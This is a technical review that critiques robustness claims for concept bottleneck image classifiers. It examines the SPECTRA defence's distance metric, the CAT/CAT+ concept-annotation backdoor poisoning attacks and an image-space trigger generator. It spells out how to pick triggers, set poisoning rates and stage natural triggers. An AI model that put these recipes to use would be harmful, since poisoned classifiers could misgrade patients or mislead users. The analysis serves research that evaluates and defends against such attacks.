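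The recommended model's distance of 14.3 is too large to be a true average, even though it is below 17.7. Suppose one bird keeps its label for every move shorter than r₁, and a second bird, with a different label, keeps its own for every move shorter than r₂. The regions covered by these moves can't overlap, so r₁ + r₂ is at most the distance between the birds, which is at most 17.7. At least one of the two birds is therefore within 8.8 of a boundary. The average over all birds can exceed 8.8 only if more than half of them receive the same label. With 15 roughly equal classes and an accuracy of 70.2%, no label can receive more than about 37% of the predictions.

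These limits apply to any classifier on this concept space, however it was trained. The first four distances in the table are well below 8.8 and could be real distances to the boundary. The other five can't be if g's outputs stay between 0 and 1. If the concept layer instead passes unbounded scores to f, larger distances become possible, but g could then increase them by multiplying all its outputs by a large number.

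An implausibly good robustness result is a reason to check how it was measured. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines an image defence that reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel value could change by half its range, and treats that result as a sign that the attack had failed for technical reasons.

### How smaller weights could inflate the result

The fixed amount κ may explain the impossible distances. This explanation comes from analyzing the formula, and Sridhar doesn't report the weights needed to confirm it.

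Multiplying all of f's weights and offsets by the same positive number scales every score but keeps their order, so the labels and boundaries stay the same. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) expresses the score of a two-class linear model as the length of the weight vector times the distance to the boundary. Dividing the score by that length removes the effect of scale.

Adding κ to the margin makes the computed distance depend on the scale of the weights again, because κ doesn't shrink with them. In the toy model with κ = 0.1, the computed distance is (3.5 + 0.1)/3.74 = 0.96. Dividing the weights and the offset by 100 raises it to (0.035 + 0.1)/0.0374 = 3.6, even though the boundary hasn't moved and every bird still gets the same label.

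| Toy weights and offset divided by | True distance | Computed distance with κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 0.94 | 2,674 |

As the weights shrink, the computed distance hardly changes at first and then grows almost in proportion to the shrinkage. Shrinking weights could therefore produce a jump similar to the reported one, from 1.97 to 14.30, without making the model more robust. Sridhar describes the reported jump as a phase transition from a vulnerable model to a robust one.

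SPECTRA's training objective also favours smaller weights. Its reward for distance has no upper limit, and training can increase it by shrinking the weights, which reduces the denominator. If the label loss is the usual cross-entropy, scores close to zero make the model treat all 15 species as about equally likely, giving a loss of about 2.7 per image. That loss is finite, so an unlimited reward can eventually outweigh it. Rescaling the weights alone would leave accuracy unchanged, so the drop to 61.6% must have another cause. Perhaps the stability term came to dominate training and left the label loss with little influence.

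Sridhar also reports that a "sparsity loss" fell from 0.95 without the defence to 0.008 at λₛ = 1, and takes this as a sign that only the most essential concepts stay active. But common sparsity penalties add up absolute values, so shrinking every value would lower the penalty even if none reached zero.

Earlier methods avoid parts of this problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also need to go slightly past the boundary, but they do it by lengthening the finished move by 2%. In the toy model this gives 0.95 at every scale. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) trains networks to keep examples away from the boundary, with a penalty of max(0, γ − d) for a correctly classified example at distance d. The penalty is zero once the distance reaches the chosen target γ, so increasing it further brings no benefit. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a related loss that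 treats the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient, to save computation. This also removes the direct incentive to shrink the denominator.

Recomputing the distances with κ set to zero would test this explanation. If the recommended model's distance fell from the published 14.3 to about 0.5, SPECTRA would have done little more than change the scale of the scores. A distance of 3 or 4 would still be a substantial improvement.

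### Does a longer concept move require a larger change to the image?

Most attackers can change only the image, so a larger concept distance protects a model only if it forces them to change the image more. Sridhar links the two distances through the Lipschitz constant of g. This is a number L such that changing the image by a distance r never moves the concept vector by more than L × r. To move the concepts by d, an attacker must therefore change the image by at least

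d / L.

This bound is correct. If L were 50, the toy bird's concept distance of 0.94 would guarantee that no image change smaller than about 0.019 could alter the label. But L may be enormous, or nobody may know a useful value for it.

Multiplying the constants of a network's individual layers gives a valid L, but usually one that is far too high (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that even before training, this product was around 10²⁷ for a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the network in Sridhar's study. With that value of L, a concept distance of 14.3 would guarantee resistance only to image changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶.

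The true constant is probably much smaller than the product of the layer constants. Khromov and Singh measured the trained network's sensitivity directly on a sample of images and found it was about 40 orders of magnitude below that product. But the largest sensitivity in a sample is only a lower bound on L. An attacker may find an image where g is more sensitive, so the sampled value can't support a guarantee.

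Designers can instead build g from layers that keep L at 1, an approach that Brau and colleagues survey. The image would then have to move at least as far as the concepts before the label changed, though that guaranteed distance may be small. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.0012 moves the image by 0.46, the undefended model's concept distance. That change per value is less than a third of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Brau and colleagues also warn that a large margin is not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small. Training that increases concept distance could therefore fail to improve robustness if it also makes g more sensitive.

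Sridhar goes further and states a theorem of monotonic transfer, according to which larger concept moves require larger input changes. This is false in general. Consider a concept predictor with two inputs and two concepts:

g(x) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂).

An attacker must change x₂ by 10 to move the concepts by (0, 1), but needs to change x₁ by only 0.2 to move them by (2, 0), which is twice as far. The Lipschitz bound still holds, with L = 10. It requires an input change of at least 0.1 for the first move and 0.2 for the second, so the change needed is 100 times the bound for the first move and equal to it for the second.

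Suppose that small changes to a photograph of a bird easily alter a wing-colour concept but hardly affect a beak-shape concept. A defence that makes the label depend more on wing colour and less on beak shape could double the concept distance and still make the attack easier. A distance that treats every concept as equally hard to change doesn't measure this effect.

Sridhar's only direct evidence about images is two examples. In one, projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.1 changes the image of a black-footed albatross around the tail, and the undefended model outputs "least auklet". In the other, noise with a budget of 0.4 is added to the breast of a sooty albatross, and the undefended model outputs "Laysan albatross". The SPECTRA model's label, with λₛ of about 0.083 in training, stays the same in both cases.

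These examples show that changes confined to one part of a bird can alter the undefended model's label, and that SPECTRA resisted two particular perturbations. They don't show how often SPECTRA would resist an attack. The budgets are also large, about 14 and 57 times the budget in the panda example if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the pictures don't demonstrate an invisible attack.

The strength of projected gradient descent can depend on the scale of the scores. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a network whose scores were so large that the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value. The attack was ineffective until the researchers divided the scores by a constant, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. SPECTRA's scores may instead be so small that the gradients are small too, and an attack whose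 step size depends on the gradient's size would then barely move. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign would mostly avoid this problem, but a fair test should still vary the scale and search for a new perturbation against the defended model.

The DeepFool algorithm could estimate the image distance by searching for the shortest pixel change that alters the output of f(g(x)). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used it on GoogLeNet, an ordinary image classifier, and found that the average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image vector. Running the same search on Sridhar's models with and without SPECTRA would test whether training had increased the pixel change an attacker needs, without assuming how concept distances relate to pixels.

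## How does a backdoor enter through poisoned concept annotations?

The attacks described so far work on a finished model. An attacker who can edit the training data can instead make the model learn a false rule. In a study first posted in 2024 and published in April 2026, Lai and colleagues describe one such method, CAT (concept-level backdoor attack), and an enhanced version, CAT+. In both, the attacker takes a small share of the training examples, overwrites some of their concept annotations with fixed values, and changes their labels to a chosen target class, but leaves the images unchanged.

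### What the attacker changes

The overwritten values are the trigger. For an image x with concept annotations c and label y, the poisoning step is

(x, c, y) → (x, c with the trigger written in, target class).

The trigger size is the number of concepts the attacker overwrites, and the injection rate is the share of training examples the attacker poisons. The main bird experiment uses injection rates of 2%, 5% and 10%. Even at 10%, a trigger of 20 concepts overwrites only 1.7% of all concept annotations, and some of those already had the trigger's value.

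Errors this rare would probably do little harm if they were random. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) added random noise to bird annotations at rates of 20% and 40%. For the species they examined, about 23% of the concepts suffered disproportionately large losses of accuracy, while most lost fairly little. Unlike random errors, CAT's errors consistently point to one label, because every poisoned example combines the same false values with the same false label.

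The false label is also the easiest part of the attack to notice. The attacker relabels examples from other classes as the target class, so anyone who opens one may see a sparrow labelled as a hawk. Researchers call this a dirty-label attack. Lai and colleagues also define a clean-label version, which poisons only examples that already belong to the target class, but they focus on the dirty-label one.

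Relabelling also makes the target class much larger. If half the CUB photographs are used for training, each species has about 30 training examples. Poisoning 10% of the training set adds nearly 600 examples to one species, and poisoning 1% still triples its size. On the AwA animal dataset, with 18,652 training images and 50 classes, 10% poisoning adds about 1,865 examples to a class that would otherwise have 373 on average. Where classes should be roughly equal in size, counting the examples in each class would expose the attack. Lai and colleagues don't discuss this check, though they tried a more elaborate detector, Neural Cleanse, which flagged the wrong classes.

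### How CAT chooses a trigger

CAT looks for concepts that have little to do with the target class:

1. It takes all training examples of the target class and an equal number of random examples from other classes.
2. It fits a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two groups apart by their concept annotations.
3. It selects the concepts whose coefficients are closest to zero.
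4. It sets all of them to 1 if most annotations in the dataset are 0, and to 0 if most are 1.

In the toy hawk model, the long tail has a weight of zero, so CAT would choose it as the trigger for "hawk". A bird with only a white breast, (0, 0, 1, 0), scores −2.5 and is not a hawk. The attacker records a long tail for many such birds and labels them "hawk". Suppose that training on these examples raises the long tail's weight from 0 to 4 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The bird still scores −2.5 without the trigger, but with the trigger, (0, 0, 1, 1), it now scores 1.5 and the model outputs "hawk".

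A single concept makes a poor trigger because every bird that really has a long tail also gets the 4 extra points, and many of them are misclassified as hawks. A trigger made of many concepts avoids this. Suppose the model has 20 irrelevant concepts and poisoning gives each a weight of 0.25. If the example bird naturally has four of them, it gains 1 point and scores −1.5. With the full trigger of all 20, it gains 5 points and scores 2.5. Lai and colleagues use a small neural network as f, which can also learn to respond more sharply to a combination of concepts than a weighted sum can.

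One argument for building the trigger from concepts with little relevance to the label is that the model is less sensitive to changes in them, which makes the attack harder to detect. This argument relies on the model's sensitivity before poisoning. After poisoning, the trigger concepts must have a large combined effect on the predicted label for the backdoor to work.

The regression may also measure relevance poorly. For one bird species, it estimates 116 coefficients from about 60 examples. A coefficient may be near zero only because the concept hardly occurs in that small sample, and a different sample of the other birds could produce a different trigger.

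### How CAT+ chooses a trigger

CAT+ builds its trigger one concept at a time. At each step it considers every remaining concept and both possible values, 0 and 1, so the trigger can mix the two, as *Guarding the Gate* (2024), which proposes a defence against these attacks, also notes. It then picks the concept and value with the highest score

Z = (p − p₀) × p / (p₀ × (1 − p₀)),

where p₀ is the target class's share of the training examples and p is its share among examples with the chosen value. With 200 equally common species, p₀ is 0.005. If 5% of the birds with spotted wings belong to the target species, spotted wings score 0.45. If 20% do, they score 7.8. Lai and colleagues call Z a Z-score, though it isn't the standard statistic of that name, which depends on the number of examples.

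After each choice, CAT+ writes the selected value into the data and searches again, until the trigger reaches the planned size. CAT+ takes about 29 seconds to choose 20 concepts, while CAT takes about 2 seconds.

The printed algorithm is unclear about how to calculate p. It first overwrites a concept in the dataset. If it does so in every example, the target class's share doesn't change, so p equals p₀ and every score is zero. It seems most likely that Lai and colleagues intended the definition of p above, which counts the examples that already have the value. Their code could clarify this, but in April 2026 their project page still listed it as "coming soon".

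On this reading, CAT and CAT+ follow almost opposite rules, since CAT picks concepts that reveal little about the target class and CAT+ picks values that are typical of it. For "hawk", CAT+ might choose a dark wing and a hooked bill. Writing these into the vector (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which scores 2.5 with the toy model's original weights, so the model outputs "hawk" even without poisoning.

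### The controlled test

To test the backdoor, Lai and colleagues take test images from outside the target class, use g to predict their concepts, overwrite 20 of those concepts with the trigger, and pass the result to f. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these examples that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In a separate test with altered images, the ASR fell from 93% to 53%.

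The table gives the main results. The target is class 0 in each dataset, and the trigger consists of 20 of 116 concepts for birds and 17 of 85 for AwA.

| Dataset | Injection rate | ASR, random concepts | ASR, CAT | ASR, CAT+ | Clean accuracy, CAT | Clean accuracy, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (80.7% before poisoning) | 2% | 0.4% | 24.4% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 80.3% |
| | 5% | 1.3% | 35.9% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
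| | 10% | 5.8% | 59.3% | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| AwA (84.7% before poisoning) | 2% | 1.6% | 31.4% | 25.3% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| | 5% | 2.8% | 50.0% | 45.4% | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| | 10% | 9.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% | 76.1% | 77.0% |

The most worrying result is CAT+ on birds at a 2% poisoning rate, where the backdoor works on more than three quarters of the examples and clean accuracy falls by less than half a point. At 10%, clean accuracy falls by about 5 points on birds and 8 on AwA. Someone who had also trained a model on clean data might notice that loss, but a user who has only the poisoned model has nothing to compare it with.

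Changed labels alone don't explain why CAT and CAT+ succeed. The random baseline relabels just as many examples, but its model rarely outputs the target class when the trigger is present.

It is less clear why random concepts do so badly. Examples poisoned with them also share a pattern and a label, and a random combination of 20 concepts should also be rare in nature. On birds at a 10% injection rate, random concepts do worse than two concepts chosen by CAT, which reach 7.6%. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to CAT's careful selection. But they report one figure per injection rate and don't say how many random sets they tried, so an unlucky draw may have contributed. They also added this baseline after an earlier preprint, which reports the same results for CAT and CAT+.

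CAT+ reaches an ASR of 93% on birds, higher than two other rules for selecting concepts. Choosing the concepts that vary most across the training set gives 12.7%. Choosing those with the largest gradients for the target class, which have the strongest immediate influence on its loss, gives 76.5%. This second rule is still more successful than CAT, at 59.3%, which suggests that irrelevant concepts are not the best choice for an attacker who mainly wants a high success rate.

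Larger triggers tend to work better, but the ASR doesn't rise steadily with size. For CAT+ on birds at 10% injection, it is 64% with 12 concepts, 39% with 15, 67% with 17 and 93% with 20. Some of these jumps may be chance, since the tables don't show the spread over repeated training runs. In a later defence experiment, Lai and colleagues report an ASR of 44.7% for CAT without a defence, while their main table lists 35.9% for the same settings. Differences of several points between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

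A theoretical bound in the same study can't describe this test. It says that

clean accuracy − accuracy with the trigger ≤ p × ΔAcc,

where p is the injection rate and ΔAcc is the average loss of accuracy on an example with the trigger. But every test example carries the trigger, so the left side should simply equal ΔAcc. With p at 10%, the bound allows a loss of at most 10 points. CAT+ sends 93% of the non-target birds to the wrong class, which leaves an accuracy of at most 7% on them and a loss of nearly 70 points. The derivation uses the share of poisoned training examples where it needs the share of test examples with the trigger.

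### How much of the success comes from poisoning?

Lai and colleagues don't report what an unpoisoned model does when someone writes the same trigger into its concept vector; their table has a dash for the clean model's ASR. This matters a great deal for CAT+. If its trigger consists of values typical of the target class, some clean models would also output that class, just as the toy model does when given a dark wing and a hooked bill. That would be an ordinary concept-space attack, not a backdoor. The same doubt applies to the gradient-based choice.

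The results at low injection rates put a rough limit on this effect. With 1% of the bird examples poisoned and a 20-concept trigger, CAT has an ASR of 6.9%. A clean model's ASR is probably no higher, unless a little poisoning weakens the trigger. Most of CAT's 59.3% ASR at the highest injection rate therefore seems to come from the poisoned data.

For CAT+, the attack success rate is 57.7% at a 1% poisoning rate. Apart from any variation between runs, the rise to 93% must come from heavier poisoning, but the trigger might achieve much of the initial 57.7% even on a clean model. The researchers could easily test this, since they already had the clean model and the trigger.

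### What can f learn if it never sees the annotations?

In the toy example, f learned directly from the false annotations. But Lai and colleagues use joint training, in which f receives only the concepts that g predicts, so f can learn the trigger only to the extent that g reproduces it on the poisoned training images.

This is difficult for g, because nothing in a photograph shows whether an attacker has poisoned its annotations. Suppose a trigger concept is normally absent, and the attacker sets it to 1 in 10% of the examples. If g can't distinguish those examples from the rest, its best prediction is about 0.1 for every image. f would then receive the same trigger value for poisoned and clean images, so it would have no trigger to associate with the target class.

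The backdoor therefore probably depends on memorisation. A large network such as the ResNet-50 in this study may be able to memorise the false concepts of individual training images. When one of these images is fed in again, g outputs the trigger, and f learns which label goes with it. New images haven't been memorised, so g predicts ordinary concepts for them and clean accuracy stays fairly high. In joint training, the label loss also pushes g towards concept values that lead to the false label on poisoned images. Lai and colleagues don't report what g predicts for the poisoned training images, which would show how closely it reproduces the trigger.

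Lai and colleagues' test with a different image network fits this account. They replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which raised the accuracy of the clean bird model to 87.3%. With 20 trigger concepts, the ASR of CAT+ fell from 93% to 72% at 10% injection and from 78% to 48% at 2%. They write the trigger in after g has run, so the difference must arise during training, perhaps because the transformer reproduces the false annotations less well. It could also be partly chance. Drops of more than 20 points suggest that the choice of image network matters, although Lai and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't depend on it.

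How f is trained should matter too. In independent training, f learns from the annotations themselves, so its training data would contain the trigger exactly as the attacker wrote it. This may make the model easier to poison, at least in a test that edits the concept vector, but Lai and colleagues test only joint training.

A backdoor can also enter a concept-based model when f isn't trained. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which a neural network, g, recognises concepts in an image and a fixed logic program, f, computes the answer from them. The attacker adds a trigger to some training images and changes their final labels, but can't change the program. For the backdoor to work, g must therefore learn to respond to the trigger by predicting false concepts that lead the program to the attacker's answer.

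When the rules that turn concepts into an answer are fixed, some targets can't be produced by any combination of concepts. Suppose a program adds a digit recognised in an image to a second digit, already known to be 3. The sum can't be 15, whatever digit the network predicts. Corallo and colleagues find that fixed rules protect well against targets that conflict with them, but give little protection when the attacker only wants a wrong answer. In a CBM with a learned f, the attacker can also teach the model a new rule, as CAT does.

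### Does the attack work for other target classes?

The 93% on birds applies to one target species. Lai and colleagues also report results for every fourth class, 50 species in all, with the same trigger size and 10% injection. The success rates are far lower:

| | CAT | CAT+ |
|---|---|---|
| ASR for class 0 | 59.3% | 93.0% |
| Mean over 50 classes | 31.2% | 34.0% |
| Median | 32.7% | 22.8% |
| Range | 0.2–90.6% | 0.03–95.1% |
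| Classes with an ASR above 50% | 12 | 18 |
| Classes with an ASR below 10% | 15 | 13 |

Of the 50 classes, class 0 has the second-highest ASR for CAT+ and the seventh-highest for CAT, so it gives a misleading impression of how well the attack works on a typical species. Lai and colleagues may not have picked it for its result, since it is the first class in the list and they describe it as their default.

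It also exaggerates the advantage of CAT+ over CAT. CAT does better for 24 of the 50 species, including class 144, where it reaches 90.6% and CAT+ reaches 9.9%. For class 148, CAT reaches 0.4% and CAT+ reaches 76.8%. On AwA, Lai and colleagues tested one more target, class 2, and both methods reached about 79% with the largest trigger.

An attacker who has the training data could train a private copy of the model with each method and use whichever works better. Taking the higher of the two published success rates for each of the 50 bird species gives an average of 47%, but four species remain below 3%. An attacker may therefore fail to force one particular wrong answer, but can choose a vulnerable species if any of several targets would do.

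Lai and colleagues suggest that the variation comes from the similarity between classes and the sparsity of the concept space, but they don't test either explanation. The small regression samples in CAT could also contribute. Clean accuracy doesn't help explain the variation, since it stays at about 74–76% whether or not the backdoor works.

### Do finer concepts make a model more vulnerable?

Lai and colleagues propose that detailed concepts increase the danger, comparing the 93% on birds with the 65% on AwA. They argue that a large set of fine-grained concepts offers more combinations that matter little for normal classification but can signal the target class. In a coarser set, they say, changing a concept such as "swims" disrupts normal classification more. They count 312 bird concepts, although the models in their experiments use 116.

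The comparison depends on which bird species the attack targets. CAT+ has an average attack success rate of 34% over 50 bird species, well below the 65% and 79% for the two AwA targets. By this measure AwA, the coarser dataset, looks more vulnerable, but two animal classes are too few to establish that either.

Their other experiments don't support the claim. They used four parts of the Large-scale Attribute Dataset (LAD): animals, electronics, fruits and vehicles. The next table gives the highest ASR at 10% injection across the trigger sizes they tried, with the number of trigger concepts in brackets. The target is always class 0.

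| Dataset | Number of concepts | CAT | CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD fruits | 58 | 96.7% (8) | not reported |
| LAD electronics | 75 | 81.8% (12) | 75.5% (8) |
| LAD vehicles | 81 | not reported | 90.6% (12) |
| AwA | 85 | 64.8% (17) | 65.3% (17) |
| CUB | 116 | 59.3% (20) | 93.0% (20) |
| LAD animals | 123 | 65.9% (10) | 79.7% (15) |

The fruit dataset has the fewest concepts and the highest attack success rate, with a trigger of only eight concepts. The LAD animal dataset has the most concepts and a lower success rate than the bird, fruit or vehicle datasets. The table therefore contradicts a simple rule that more concepts make a model more vulnerable, but it can't show that fewer concepts do, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

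Some of the LAD results are hard to attribute. The fruit table is labeled CAT, but the 96.7% success rate is attributed to CAT+ in the text. The text also gives CAT+ success rates of 93.8% on animals and 84.6% on electronics, but both numbers appear only in the fruit table. It is therefore uncertain which method achieved the highest rate, but the number of fruit concepts is clearly low.

Most of the LAD annotations are also artificial. Only 20 images per class, about 5% of the fruit images, have real ones. Lai and colleagues generated the rest at random from the class averages. If 60% of the annotated apples are red, each remaining apple has a 60% chance of being labelled "red", whatever its colour in the photograph. Results on these datasets show that the attack can work with other sets of concepts, but they are weaker evidence about models whose concepts describe each image.

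### Attacking the images that define a concept

Some tools define a concept through example images instead of annotating the whole training set. To define "striped" for an existing network, a user collects images with and without stripes. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by the network's internal activations. This gives a direction from "not striped" to "striped", called a concept activation vector. Some post-hoc CBMs use these vectors to compute their concepts.

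In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge attack the example images used to define a concept, such as stripes. They use projected gradient descent to change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The untargeted attack moves the network's internal values for the striped images towards the average for a set of unrelated images, so the direction computed from them no longer represents stripes. The targeted attack moves them towards the average for another concept. Neither attack changes the network being explained or its predictions.

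*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* tests this kind of attack on TCAV, which estimates how much a concept contributes to a class by checking whether moving along the concept's direction makes the network more confident in that class. An untargeted attack on 40 images per concept made scales appear much less important for recognising snakes, although the effect depended on the species and the layer. A targeted attack on pictures of corgis made "corgi" appear important for recognising honeycombs. The attacker doesn't need the exact network, since images altered for one network also hid the importance of stripes for zebras in two others, except in one layer of a vision transformer. The paper's 2021 preprint adds that the attack works on a version of TCAV that compares two concepts.

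These tools are fragile even without an attacker. Brown and Kvinge also tested a method that generates pictures of what a neuron responds to, steered towards a chosen concept. They measured how far the pictures moved from those of two normal runs, which differed from each other by 0.26. The attack produced distances of 1.39 and 1.34, but adding random noise to the example images produced 1.21 and 1.14, so the attack's optimisation added fairly little.

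They didn't test CBMs. A post-hoc CBM that takes its concepts from such directions would inherit any false direction, so an attacker could corrupt a concept with a few dozen images and without touching any labels. It is unknown whether this could also plant a reliable backdoor, since a wrong direction affects every input, not only those with a trigger.

An attacker can also exploit the images without the concept. Users choose these images rather arbitrarily, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) points out that the direction, and therefore the TCAV score, can depend strongly on which ones they choose. It proposes an attack that aims to push the score towards 0 or 1, so that a concept seems to count consistently against or in favour of a class.

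## Can the backdoor be triggered through an image?

The 93% attack success rate for CAT+ comes from editing the concept vector, but a real attacker has to produce an image that makes g output the trigger's 20 values. The street-sign attack by Gu and colleagues avoids this problem, because the sticker from the training photographs also works on a real sign. CAT leaves the training images unchanged, so nobody can spot the poisoning from the images alone, but the attacker has no visible pattern to reuse later.

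### Training a network to produce the trigger

Lai and colleagues call their solution Image2Trigger_c. It uses a U-Net, a neural network that takes an image and outputs another of the same size. A U-Net shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then expands it again, with shortcuts between the two halves that preserve fine detail. Training repeats these steps:

1. The U-Net takes a bird photograph x and outputs an altered version, x′.
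2. The poisoned model's g predicts the concepts in x′.
3. A concept loss measures how far these predictions are from the trigger.
4. A similarity loss measures the distance between x′ and x across all pixel values.
5. An optimiser adjusts the U-Net to reduce the concept loss + α × the similarity loss.

A large α keeps the change small but makes the trigger harder to reach. Lai and colleagues don't report the α they used, and they set no limit on how much each pixel value may change.

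This loss doesn't include the label, so the U-Net learns only to make g output the trigger, and the backdoor in f must then change the prediction. Once trained, the U-Net alters a new photograph in a single pass, whereas projected gradient descent starts a new search for every image.

Lai and colleagues trained the U-Net on the CUB training images and tested it on the full test set, using a model poisoned with CAT+ at a 10% injection rate. The ASR was 53.29% with the altered images and 93.01% when the researchers edited the concepts directly. They attribute the gap to information that g loses. Direct editing also sets the 20 trigger concepts to exactly 0 or 1 and leaves the other 96 unchanged, which is hard to do by changing pixels. The U-Net may also contribute to the gap, since a separate search for each image might find better perturbations and raise the ASR above 53%.

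The test also covers only class 0, an unusually vulnerable species. If using altered images reduced the ASR by the same proportion for every species, the average would fall from 34% to about 19%.

### How visible is the change?

Lai and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 32.4 decibels and a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.92, both measures of image quality.

PSNR depends on the root-mean-square change: square the change in every pixel value, average the squares and take the square root. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

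PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square change).

A PSNR of 32.4 therefore corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 255 / 10^1.62 ≈ 6 on the 0–255 scale. In the panda example, no value changes by more than about 1.8.

This root-mean-square change is an average over the image, so it doesn't show the largest change. An attacker could get a figure of 6 by changing every value by 6, or almost the same figure by turning only a patch of 6 by 6 pixels from black to white in an image of 256 by 256. A perturbation budget of 6 would allow the first change but not the second. Any change within that budget has a root-mean-square of at most 6, but the reverse doesn't hold.

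SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark of two images in small windows, then averages the window scores. Identical images score 1. The same noise lowers the score much more in a smooth area than in a detailed one. With the usual constants, random noise of size 6 gives a score of about 0.61 in a perfectly flat window, but 0.99 in a window where the pixel values vary by about 50. An average of 0.92 could therefore come from an image in which the bird looks untouched but the sky is visibly grainy.

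Lai and colleagues conclude that the changes are largely imperceptible, but they report no test in which people compared the original and altered photographs. In the caption to their sample images, they list image similarity as a current limitation.

### One success rate, two attacks

The claim that the attack works through images grew stronger between versions of the study. In the 2024 preprint, *CAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues measured success by writing the trigger into g's stored predictions. In the 2025 version, they posed Image2Trigger_c as a new problem for other researchers and described a U-Net trial, which they called "merely an initial demo", in the final appendix. By 2026, they had moved the trial into the main text as evidence of practical feasibility, and the project page advertises "practical image-space attacks".

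The two accounts give the same success rate for different attacks:

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning method | CAT | CAT+ |
| ASR with edited concepts | 59.28% | 93.01% |
| ASR with altered images | 53.29% | 53.29% |
| Image quality | "Image similarity" of 0.0104 | SSIM 0.92, PSNR 32.4 dB |

Two separate experiments on thousands of photographs would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places. The 2026 paper may have an old result listed under the wrong attack, or the preprint may have the wrong attack name. Lai and colleagues don't comment on the match.

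The difference affects how well Image2Trigger_c seems to work. If the result is for CAT, the attacker loses only 6 points by altering images instead of editing concepts, and the weakest part of the attack is the backdoor itself. If it is for CAT+, the attacker loses 40 points, and the weakest part is the U-Net or g.

The preprint also gives a trigger success rate of 72.17%, the share of altered images for which g output the trigger. This rate does not fully fit either account. If those images were classified as the target class as often as edited vectors are, they alone would produce an ASR of 67% with CAT+, which is too high. With CAT, they would produce an ASR of 43%, and the remaining successes would have to come from images for which g output an incomplete trigger.

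The image quality is also uncertain. In their preprint, Lai and colleagues give no formula for "image similarity" and write that it needed improvement. If it is the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change is about 26 out of 255, four times the change implied by the later PSNR.

### What does the poisoning add?

An attacker who can alter every pixel might not need a backdoor. Ordinary adversarial perturbations fool unpoisoned CBMs too, as in Sridhar's albatross examples, although those allowed larger perturbations than the change considered here. An ordinary targeted attack is also easier than Image2Trigger_c, because it can use any concept vector that gives the target label and doesn't have to reproduce 20 particular values.

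In the toy hawk model, a bird with only a white breast scores −2.5, and the shortest move to the "hawk" boundary has length 2.5/3.74 = 0.67. If we add 20 irrelevant concepts, all absent in this bird, and poisoning gives each a weight of 0.25, switching all 20 on makes the model classify the bird as a hawk. That move has length √20 ≈ 4.5, while the shortest move in the poisoned model has length 0.64. The poisoning therefore barely helps an attacker who uses the shortest move.

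A real f may respond more sharply to the trigger than this weighted sum does, and some concepts are easier to change through pixels than others. Only an experiment can determine whether the backdoor helps, and it needs four results:

| Attack on the image | Poisoned model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained to produce the trigger | 53.29% | Not reported |
| Attack aimed directly at the target label | Not reported | Not reported |

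The top-right cell would show whether the trigger works without poisoning, which is also unknown for edited concepts. If the ASR on the clean model were close to 50%, the poisoning would have contributed almost nothing.

The bottom row would show whether aiming for the trigger is worthwhile. If a direct attack on the clean model succeeded on 95% of images, an attacker with access to the pixels would do better not to poison the training data. If it succeeded on only 10%, and the U-Net reached 53% on the poisoned model but not on the clean one, the backdoor would give the attacker an advantage.

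All four attacks would need the same limit on the change to the image. One option is to allow each pixel value to change by at most 6, which keeps the PSNR above 32 decibels. The U-Net would then need retraining under that limit, since nobody has reported the largest change it makes to a pixel value. The direct attack should also take two forms. Training the same U-Net on the label instead of the trigger would isolate the effect of the attack's goal, and using projected gradient descent would measure how well an attacker could do by searching separately for each image.

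Lai and colleagues assume an attacker who only poisons the data, but training the U-Net also requires access to the gradient of the finished g, or at least a good substitute. The attacker could train a private copy on the same data, but Lai and colleagues don't report testing whether images made with a copy activate the backdoor in the original. An attacker with a copy could also use it to make ordinary adversarial images, which often transfer between networks.

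### Triggers that occur naturally or can be staged

A backdoor would be more useful to an attacker if it worked without computed changes to the pixels. The trigger in a CBM is a list of named attributes, so the attacker could find an object that has them, or add them to an object before someone photographs it. Neither method requires the model's weights or access to the image file. A natural trigger could even work without the attacker present. For example, if the trigger were an unusual combination of findings on a knee X-ray, the model would misgrade every patient who had it.

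The trigger has to be rare enough to preserve ordinary accuracy but simple enough to find in a photograph or stage for one. Suppose each trigger concept appears in 20% of photographs, independently of the others. Of CUB's 11,788 photographs, about 470 would contain a two-concept trigger, four would contain a five-concept trigger, and probably none would contain an eight-concept trigger. For CAT+ at a 10% injection rate and target class 0, Lai and colleagues report an ASR of 27% with two concepts, 42% with five and 64% with eight, again by editing the vector. A trigger of five to eight concepts might therefore be a workable compromise, although real attributes tend to occur together, which would change these counts.

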